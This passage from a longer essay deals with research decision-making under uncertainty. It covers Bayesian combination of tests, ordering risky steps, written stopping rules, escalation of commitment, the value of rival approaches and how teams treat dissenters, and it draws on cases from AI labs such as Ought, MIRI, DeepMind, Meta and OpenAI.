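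The evidence slightly favours the view that more effort would have helped. Ought had listed fixes it had not tried, such as letting critics explain their objections as well as quote the review, and human labour made larger trials costly. But the trees repeatedly grew, which suggests that the framing may have been wrong. Some critics of factored cognition thought it would inherit the coordination problems of ordinary organisations. Others doubted the comparison because members of a company have competing interests and copies of one person might not.

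Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer (posting as jungofthewon), thought people could forever trade examples for and against splitting up tasks. Byun was more interested in how the field could learn from results, and suggested borrowing methods such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

Ought did not accept that the idea had failed. In a 2022 question-and-answer session, *AMA Ought*, its staff described how Elicit used language models for small reasoning steps, and named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in the approach. By then about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. Their use shows that they found it useful, but not that splitting up a question exposes a deceptive expert, which was the original problem.

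### Substitutes for a curve

A toy problem with a known answer can make failures more informative. If the experiment is easy to run and a program can check the result, the team can repeat it until they trust their execution, which raises q. Redwood moved to automatically checkable tasks for this reason. Success on a toy problem may not carry over to the real one, so the toy problem has to contain the difficulty the approach is meant to overcome. The known answers also need checking. When Ought examined 12 supposedly true claims that its method had rejected, it found that five were ambiguous as to whether they were true.

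Dated milestones suit theoretical work better, provided that the team fixes the categories in advance. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows how changing the categories can hide mistakes. For 2016, MIRI had expected little progress on how an agent can reason about a more capable successor, and significant progress on learning human values and tolerating errors, but the opposite happened. MIRI later put most of this work into one category, where the forecasting errors partly cancelled out and, as MIRI itself pointed out, made its forecasts look more accurate than they had been. A team can avoid this problem by asking an outsider to score its predictions under the original headings. Milestones should also name results that a sceptic would not expect, because a team can publish three papers on schedule without getting closer to its goal.

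A third option is to choose a task on which a simple method could win, as linear probes did against SAEs. In the first version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that filtering with an adversarially trained classifier reduced unsafe story completions from 2.4% to 0.002%. The classifier without adversarial training reached 0.003%, so nearly all the improvement came from an ordinary classifier with a very cautious cut-off. For Ought, a useful comparison would be a single judge who sees the whole argument. If that judge did much better than the group, splitting up the argument would be losing information that the judges needed.

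Even deconfusion could be tested this way. MIRI argued that once someone clears up a confusion, others can learn the result. A team could teach its new concepts to one group of newcomers and give another group the best earlier writing on the subject. Both groups would try problems that the team had solved but not published. If the first group did no better, the team could still blame its teaching or its choice of problems, but it would have a specific failure to investigate.

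## Deciding whether to continue, switch or do both

Any of these tests can be wrong, so a team has to combine the results of several and weigh the odds against the resources that continuing would take and the gains it could bring.

### Combining imperfect tests

Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its representation is wrong and a 70% chance that it only lacks capacity. It runs a test that comes out positive 80% of the time when the representation is wrong and 30% of the time when it isn't. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem puts the chance of a wrong representation at

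(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.53.

A positive result from a second, independent test raises the chance to 75%. A negative result on the first test would have lowered it to 11%.

Suppose also that continuing costs 10 units, and returns 30 if capacity was the limit and nothing otherwise.

| Evidence | Chance that the representation is wrong | Expected gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|
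| No tests | 30% | +11 |
| One positive result | 53% | +4 |
| Two independent positive results | 75% | −2.6 |

After one positive result the team should continue, even though its representation is probably wrong, because success would return three times what the team puts in. Continuing loses on average only when the chance of a wrong representation passes two-thirds. A single test therefore has no value here, since the team would continue whatever the result. Two tests both come out positive about a quarter of the time, and stopping then saves 2.6 units, so the pair is worth about 0.7 units on average.

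These figures compare continuing with doing nothing. If switching to another representation had an expected gain of 5 units, a single positive result would justify the switch.

The second test provides its full weight of evidence only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the reinforcement-learning study, a fault in numerical precision lowered the fitted ceiling. The same fault would have affected a second curve fitted to runs of the same software, so agreement between the two curves would have added very little evidence. Similarly, wrong test labels can distort both a learning curve and an ablation if they share a test set.

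Suppose the second test repeats the first one's result half the time and is otherwise independent. Two positive results then raise the chance of a wrong representation to only 61%, and continuing has an expected gain of +1.6 instead of a loss. In this example, the team should continue if the second test repeats the first more than about 27% of the time. Before multiplying the probabilities, the team should ask what single fault could have made both tests positive.

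The 80% and 30% are also guesses. If the test gives a false alarm half the time, two independent positive results leave the chance at 52%. A team can estimate the false-alarm rate by running its test on systems it knows are short of data, such as a good model trained on a small part of its usual dataset.

### Starting with the risky, cheap steps

A team considering a switch still has to decide what to try first. In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time, which tend to be those that are likely to fail and quick to try. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, but often a hard part then failed and made the earlier work useless.

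Suppose a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and the project needs every step to succeed. If a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step, the team should start with the step that has the highest

(1 − p) / T.

Steinhardt reaches this order by comparing the expected time saved, and warns that the comparison becomes intractable with many steps. However, if the steps are independent, sorting by this ratio always gives the best order. In a second method, Steinhardt assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment during a step, and sorts by ln(1/p) / T.

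The two methods can give different orders. In one of the essay's examples, an easy task takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first method puts the easy task first (0.20 against 0.15 per hour), and the second puts the hard task first (0.23 against 0.21). The choice hardly matters here, because under the first method's assumption the work takes an average of 246 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first.

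The order matters much more when the steps differ widely, as in this invented plan for changing a model's input features:

| Step | Chance of success | Days | (1 − p) / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the new features separate known collisions | 70% | 2 | 0.150 |
| Train a small model on the new features | 60% | 10 | 0.040 |
| Rebuild the data pipeline | 95% | 30 | 0.002 |

In this order, the team spends an average of 21.6 days before the plan fails or succeeds. If it starts with the step most likely to succeed and ends with the least likely, it spends an average of 38.6 days.

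In real projects, steps often depend on each other, and the small model may seem to need the new pipeline. Steinhardt suggests looking for a low-effort way to learn whether a step is feasible before completing it. The team could prepare a few thousand examples by hand, or use a "cheating" version of a difficult component, as in a substitution test.

Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from one failure. A team that says "we tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to do X. The team learns more by finding out why the attempt failed, because the same cause may rule out many other versions of X. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although the data needed to see this was available within a couple of weeks.

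The evidence that this method speeds up research is thin. Steinhardt went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months, but that is one person's experience, and he writes that other changes contributed.

### A stopping rule written in advance

Continuing doesn't have to mean committing the whole budget. After two positive tests, spending all 10 units loses 2.6 on average. But suppose the first 2 units would reveal whether capacity was the limit. The team could then stop if it wasn't, and the expected gain would be

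0.247 × 20 − 0.753 × 2 = +3.4.

The gain depends on the team stopping when the results are bad, so the team has reason to write down the conditions for stopping beforehand. Meservy and Niederman observe in *Pulling the Plug* that their field, information systems, had plenty of advice on finding research projects but little on when to end them.

Suppose a classifier has an error of 16% after training on 50,000 examples, and the team needs 12% and can afford 800,000 examples. Going to 200,000 would use a fifth of the labelling budget and is halfway to 800,000 on a logarithmic scale. If the error follows a pure power law that reaches 12% at 800,000 examples, it will be √(0.16 × 0.12), or 13.9%, at 200,000. If the power law has a floor, the error must be even lower at 200,000, because improvement slows down later. An error clearly above 13.9% therefore means that the classifier is not on track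 to reach 12%. The standard error on a test of 10,000 items is about 0.35 points, so the team sets its limit at 14.5% to make it unlikely that sampling noise alone ends the project.

| Part of the rule | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Measure | Error on the relabelled 10,000-item test, averaged over three training runs |
| Threshold | 14.5% or lower with 200,000 training examples |
| Date | 30 April 2027 |
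| Budget | 150,000 new labels and 3,000 GPU-hours |
| If the project misses | Stop labelling and spend the remaining money on new input features |
| Who decides | A manager who did not start the project |

The rule can still end a project that would have succeeded, because it assumes that the learning curve follows a power law, and some curves stay flat for a long time and then drop. The team may also discover a bug in April that explains the poor result. The team should allow an extension for a fault that an outsider can confirm, but not for a feeling that the method needs more time, since a team could say that about any stalled project.

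### Escalation of commitment

The rule includes its last line because people may judge their own projects too kindly. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a choice after it has started to go badly. The best-known experiment on it is Barry Staw's, from 1976. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment in detail.

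Staw asked 240 students to act as financial officers of an invented company. Some gave 10 million dollars to one of its two divisions, while others learned that a different officer had already done so. All then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions. Students gave more to the previously funded division if they had chosen it themselves or if it had done badly, and they gave the most if both were true.

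Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it |
|---|---|---|
| The division had recovered | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| The division had declined | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility again increased the investment, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But bad results reduced it, the opposite of what Staw found, and there was no sign that responsibility mattered more after a failure. Even people who had chosen the declining division gave it less than half of the money, though still more than people who had inherited the choice.

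Other replications have found less support for Staw's finding. Białek and colleagues, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's replication database lists that failed replication and one study with mixed results in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

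These experiments used imaginary money, but Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, used small cash payments in a card game based on poker. The 51 players made all the bets themselves in half of the 100 rounds, and the computer made the first bets in the other half. Players were more likely to keep betting after their own bets than after the computer's. They might have kept betting only because they had preferred that option all along, but the effect of responsibility appeared again in two further experiments that measured preferences.

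The evidence supports the claim that people are modestly biased towards their own earlier choices, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that failure itself makes them invest more.

A stopping rule may not remove the bias towards continuing if the team writes the rule itself. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues (1997) gave senior executives decisions about failing new products and tested five ways to make them less reluctant to stop. Giving the executives better information did little, as did asking them to commit to their own rules at the launch. The most effective remedy was bringing in a new person to make the decision, followed closely by committing in advance to a predetermined rule, but no remedy removed the bias completely. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan also tested separating the first decision from the later one, in a working organisation,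 and found conditional support for it.

A new decision-maker can make the opposite mistake. In the card game, players who had not placed the earlier bets were more likely to give up on a hand worth playing. So a manager who takes over the decision should also apply the written threshold rather than rely on a fresh impression of the project.

### Why a field may need rival approaches

Different groups in a field can work on different approaches, so the field doesn't have to rely on a single judgement about which to pursue. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that dividing the work this way can be best even when everyone agrees which approach looks better. Each additional researcher on an approach usually adds less than the one before, so at some point the next researcher is more useful on another approach.

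For example, suppose n researchers working on approach A succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ), and n working on approach B succeed with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ). If ten researchers all choose A, the chance of success is 58%. If six work on A and four on B, and the approaches fail independently, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 67%.

Researchers who each choose the more promising approach will all choose A. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise Kitcher's surprising point that fame-seeking scientists may do better as a group than pure truth-seekers. Suppose, in the example, that the people working on a successful approach share the credit equally. B is then attractive while few people work on it, and no one gains by moving once seven are on A and three on B, a division that also has a 67% chance of success.

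Communication can destroy this variety. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who, in each round, chose the method they thought was better, then updated their beliefs from their own results and those of connected colleagues. Communities whose members saw fewer of each other's results were sometimes more reliable, but they took longer to agree.

In an invented example, an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows the second figure. Ten scientists try the new method ten times each. If they pool their 100 trials, there is about a 13% chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half. Everyone then goes back to the old method, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If each scientist sees only their own ten trials, each has a 26% chance of giving up on the new method, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in half a million.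 Those who keep testing can gradually persuade the rest with their results, as long as there is some communication between them.

In a 2010 paper, Zollman showed that stubbornness can similarly protect a good theory, because scientists with strong initial opinions don't drop it after a few bad results. A community that is both stubborn and poorly connected does badly, since its members may never agree.

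Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), ran the model over a wider range of settings and found that fewer links help only when learning is hard, with few scientists, few trials in each round, and methods that are almost equally good. The example above meets these conditions. With 100 scientists instead of ten, the chance that the pooled first round misleads everyone is below 0.1%, so fewer links would mostly slow them down. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community usually can't tell whether it is in this situation. They consider the more general finding, that a period of diverse approaches helps, to be much more robust.

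*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes the same general case, and argues that many known aids to group problem-solving work by helping groups keep different solutions for longer. *Exploit or Explore?* provides some evidence from real research. It models how scientific labs divide their resources, and its simulations suggest that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored.

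This reasoning doesn't justify funding every alternative. In the example with ten researchers, if B's maximum chance of success were 5% instead of 40%, the best plan would be to put all ten on A. The benefit of pursuing both also shrinks when they depend on the same doubtful dataset, because they can then fail together.

For a small team, half the budget may be too little for either approach. It can keep most of its people on the approach with the higher expected gain and run a pilot of the other. The pilot has to be large enough to test the approach fairly, since a small pilot could have led researchers to abandon neural translation.

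## How teams treat members who think the approach is wrong

A pilot of a rival approach needs someone who believes in it, and that person may already be on the team, arguing that the current approach cannot reach its goal. Experiments can test this methodological objection. Someone who objects on grounds of safety or ethics may expect the approach to work and still want the team to stop. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on such grounds in September 2026, and Digital Market Reports reported in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that David Robinson had left OpenAI over similar concerns by early October. In alignment research, someone who thinks a safety method cannot work may also think it dangerous to rely on it, but the team can still test whether the method works.

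### Sincere and assigned dissent

Teams that want more criticism sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes a first experiment in which groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed a personal-injury case by computer. All of them favoured low compensation. They then read arguments written by the researchers that seemed to come from the other members. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one member argued for high compensation, using the same arguments whether the dissent was presented as sincere or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter.

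People who faced a sincere dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same script in every condition. In the devil's advocate conditions, the other members knew that she believed the script, knew that she disbelieved it, or didn't know what she thought. Afterwards they listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of the solutions. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew she believed the arguments. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can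 hope to persuade a person who is playing a part.

These experiments measured what individuals wrote after reading a script, and a longer list of solutions doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews in which techniques such as devil's advocacy did improve group decisions. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds. Groups persisted less with a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Assigning a devil's advocate may therefore help when added to sincere dissent, but it seems a poor replacement for it.

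### Groups whose members know different things

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissent improves group decisions. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers divided the information so that almost no student could identify the best candidate alone. Each student learned all the strengths but only two of the six weaknesses of each inferior candidate. For the best candidate, each student learned all the weaknesses but only three of the seven strengths.

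The students wrote down which candidate they preferred, and the researchers used these preferences to form the groups. In a fourth condition, every member received all the information.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same inferior candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagree, and nobody prefers the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
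| Every member has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Dissent seemed to help even when everyone was wrong, probably because it made people talk longer. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. A single dissenter helped about as much as disagreement among all three members.

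The evidence that wrong dissenters help is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.044), and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.065. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit, as 12% of groups with conflicting preferences chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups that agreed. Having one member who is right helps much more clearly, although 38% of those groups still chose the wrong candidate.

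The experiment also differs from a research plateau. In the groups with divided information, the best candidate never started with a majority, and the researchers told everyone that one candidate was clearly the best. A team on a plateau doesn't know whether its majority is wrong. If the majority is right, a longer argument takes time and may lead the team to the wrong conclusion, and the experiment did not measure either effect.

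But research teams do divide information in a similar way. One engineer may have seen the training logs, another may have noticed mislabelled test items, and a third may have tried the rival method in a previous job. If they agree quickly, they may never put these facts together.

### Disagreement in working teams

*Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (De Dreu and West, 2001) found that, in real organisations, teams with more minority dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that such studies measured dissent by asking people to recall it. Members of a successful team may remember more dissent because they believe that good teams argue.

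*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) combined 268 samples of teams. Task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, had an average correlation of −0.09 with performance. The correlation varied a lot between settings, with 80% of the estimated true values between −0.48 and 0.30. If those values follow a bell curve, about 38% are positive. Other kinds of conflict had stronger negative correlations with performance: −0.28 for personal friction, −0.33 for disputes about how to organise the work, and −0.38 for struggles over status.

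Task conflict also had a worse association with performance in samples where it went together with personal friction. Methodological dissent can bring this friction because saying the approach is wrong also implies that its leader chose badly, so a disagreement about a learning curve can easily turn into one about who should be in charge.

Conflict and team performance are negatively correlated, but this may be because failing teams argue, and a plateau would produce the same pattern. Consistent with this, the correlation was weaker in studies that measured conflict and performance at different times, and in studies where someone outside the team rated its performance.

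Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between student teams and others, so the use of students alone is not a good reason to dismiss the experiments. The association was also more negative for production and service work than for other tasks, which is mildly encouraging for research. But laboratory discussions last less than an hour, while research results can take years to judge.

Evidence from senior managers is less encouraging. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) combined data from 78 articles in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* and concluded that disagreement among top managers about strategy damages both their relationships and their exchange of information. A dispute over research direction is more like these disagreements than like choosing a pilot, because the participants have careers and budgets at stake.

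### How managers rate people who object

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged accepted practice with those who defended it, in three studies summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. In a survey covering 281 restaurants, challengers received worse performance ratings. Challengers might have been worse at their jobs, so Burris asked 45 business students and professionals to act as managers and judge an employee from written material. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and poorer performers than defenders, and were less willing to adopt challengers' ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates ran the supply system of an imaginary bookshop chain, and challengers again got lower ratings and less support.

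NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two newer studies in which Troy Smith and four co-authors reached a similar result. They surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks, and gave 528 American adults a scenario in which they were the leader. Leaders gave less authority to people who challenged them, apparently because they felt threatened. The exception was challengers who also helped the leader, for instance with a heavy workload, and in both studies leaders did not feel threatened by them.

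None of these studies shows that the challengers were right, and a manager may turn down an idea because it is bad. Research managers may also welcome criticism more than restaurant managers do. But a research manager often controls access to computing power, so a manager who thinks poorly of a dissenter can keep them from collecting evidence. The lack of results then seems to confirm the manager's opinion.

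### LeCun's departure from Meta

Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta after 12 years. In a post quoted by Channels TV (2025), he said he was starting a company to continue the research programme he had pursued there for several years. The programme rests on his view that language models do not understand the physical world. He praised the laboratory he had founded at Meta and did not present the move as a protest.

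Meta said it would partner with LeCun's new company and have access to its work, on terms it did not disclose, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun to Leave Meta and Launch Startup*. Meta had recently shifted towards language models and set up a new unit under Alexandr Wang. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) notes that when LeCun announced his departure, he had not said publicly whether this upheaval contributed to it. The announcement also did not make clear whether Meta's leaders rejected his technical argument or only considered his work less urgent than competing with other companies' models.

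Meta kept LeCun as chief AI scientist for seven years, so it did not push out a critic quickly. By December he was seeking investment that would value his new company at about $3.5 billion, according to the journalist Dave Smith (2025). The investment would let him test his idea outside Meta, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right.

### Tworek's departure from OpenAI

Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. In a podcast interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he wanted to do risky basic research that was no longer possible there. He was interested in new architectures and continual learning, where a model keeps learning from new data after its initial training. He blamed competition between companies, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries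 so high that researchers were afraid to risk their jobs for this.

*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) describes the dispute using anonymous sources. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising.

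Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the wider complaint that the company neglected such work, saying that long-term research received most of its computing power and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. Both accounts could be true, since a company can do a lot of long-term research and still refuse a particular project. Neither describes Tworek's proposal in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether Pachocki turned down a good idea.

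Tworek has since founded the company Core Automation and calls the transformer architecture the bottleneck in AI. In an interview reported in Chinese in 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁*, he credits OpenAI's leaders, including Pachocki, with committing computing power to the reasoning models at a crucial moment. Pachocki therefore seems to have backed one of Tworek's unproven ideas and refused another, so it would be hard to conclude that OpenAI simply punishes dissent.

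### An open disagreement at Google DeepMind

People who disagree about method can stay on the same team, as they did on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In the public exchange with Marks about the team's sparse-autoencoder results, Neel Nanda acknowledged that team members disagreed about how much the experiment should change their minds. He did not say who held which view, or whether anyone had opposed the decision to lower the priority of such work.

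The team published its negative results in a forum post without waiting to write a paper, and critics could reply there. The forum's editors featured the post, partly because its conclusions seemed well matched to the evidence. Such recognition may make it easier for other teams to admit doubts, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

### How often dissenters are right

The dissenters people remember are not a representative sample, and neither are the plateaus. People recall Bourlard's plea for tolerating higher error rates partly because neural networks later succeeded, and nobody knows how many researchers argued for alternatives that failed. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes Chen's job of ranking 300 projects, each run by researchers who believe in it. If ten of those projects eventually mattered a great deal, the researchers would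 have been right about one project in 30.

A rough estimate from the pilot-selection experiment suggests that a dissenter who is wrong five times out of six could still improve a group's decision, at least when the majority is also wrong. In a preliminary test, 11% of 83 students with partial information preferred the best candidate. If such students formed random groups of three, and two agreed on an inferior candidate while the third disagreed, the dissenter would prefer the best candidate about 16% of the time. Using the success rates in the table, these groups would choose correctly about 32% of the time, compared with 7% for groups without dissent.

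A dissenter can also be right about the limit but wrong about the remedy. The researchers who added learned features to part-based object detectors correctly identified a weakness in the old features, but their features gained only a few points. More recently, Tworek was right that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, but he has acknowledged that he originally expected it to lead directly to artificial general intelligence. He now thinks continual learning and perception beyond text are also needed.

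A team should therefore estimate separately how likely a dissenter is to be right about the limit and, if so, how likely the proposed remedy is to work. Suppose these chances are 30% and 20%, which gives the remedy a 6% chance of success. If success is worth 30 units, trying the remedy returns 1.8 units on average. That is enough to justify a pilot that costs 1 unit, but moving the whole team at a cost of 20 units would lose 18.2 on average.

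This policy will look bad most of the time. With a 6% success rate, ten independent pilots have a 54% chance of all failing. A manager who judges the policy by its first few results will probably cancel it, even though it is worthwhile on average.

### Giving a dissenter a fair test

The evidence for particular practices is mostly indirect, since it comes from short experiments and individual cases. The easiest practice to try is having each member privately write down what the current approach will achieve by a certain date, before the leader speaks. The researchers in the pilot-selection study knew who disagreed because they had collected everyone's preferences before the discussion, whereas a leader in an ordinary meeting may never find out.

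A team can also compare the two sides by their numerical predictions. Suppose the leader gives a 70% chance that four times as much data will bring the error below the target, and the dissenter gives 20%. If the error stays above the target, the odds shift in the dissenter's favour by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and if it falls below, they shift in the leader's favour by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. One result is rarely decisive, but if three independent tests with the same forecasts all missed the target, the odds would shift in the dissenter's favour by a factor of about 19. The comparison is fair only if both people predict the same measurement, and it tests the diagnosis rather than the dissenter's remedy.

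Both sides also need to agree in advance on a test and on how much a failure would count. In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, for example, suppose a leader thinks a probe built from a few dictionary entries has an 80% chance of matching an ordinary probe if the dictionary is good, and a 30% chance if it is bad. A critic puts the chances at 40% and 30%, because even a perfect dictionary might not help such a probe. Both initially think the dictionary is equally likely to be good or bad. After a failure, the leader's estimate that it is bad rises to 78%, but the critic's rises only to 54%. If they had compared these figures before the experiment, they would have known that it could not settle their disagreement.

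Even a well-chosen test would not settle some disagreements about whether to continue, because people can agree about an experiment and still want different things from the tool. Marks, for example, thought that only about 35% of the value of interpretability came from discovering unexpected problems in models, and suspected that Nanda's side put nearly all of it there.

A small protected budget lets the dissenter run the test. Criddle's sources said that OpenAI researchers outside language models often received too little computing power to validate their ideas. A grant too small to test an idea can be worse than an open refusal, because the project fails without revealing anything about the idea. The team could ask the dissenter to name the smallest experiment whose failure would change his or her mind, and either fund it or decline it. The budget also has to remain in place during a crisis,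 when managers are most tempted to reclaim resources. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT.

The main evidence for protected budgets comes from the simulations in which groups do better when they keep several approaches going for a while. Pilots may also be getting easier to run. Tworek argues that AI agents greatly reduce the work of coding new architectures, and he hopes to shorten some experiments from a month to a day. He has an obvious interest in this claim because his company is built on it, but a team can easily check it by asking an agent to build the dissenter's pilot.

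Outside reviewers are useful because they have less reason to see criticism as a threat to their position. The experiments on failing products also supported bringing in a new decision-maker, and Marks, an outsider, raised the main objection to DeepMind's probe test. But outsiders have commitments too (Marks had used sparse autoencoders in earlier work), and they may lack practical knowledge that the team has never written down. A review is therefore likely to be most useful before the experiment, when the reviewer can ask both sides what each result would mean before either knows which answer will help its case.
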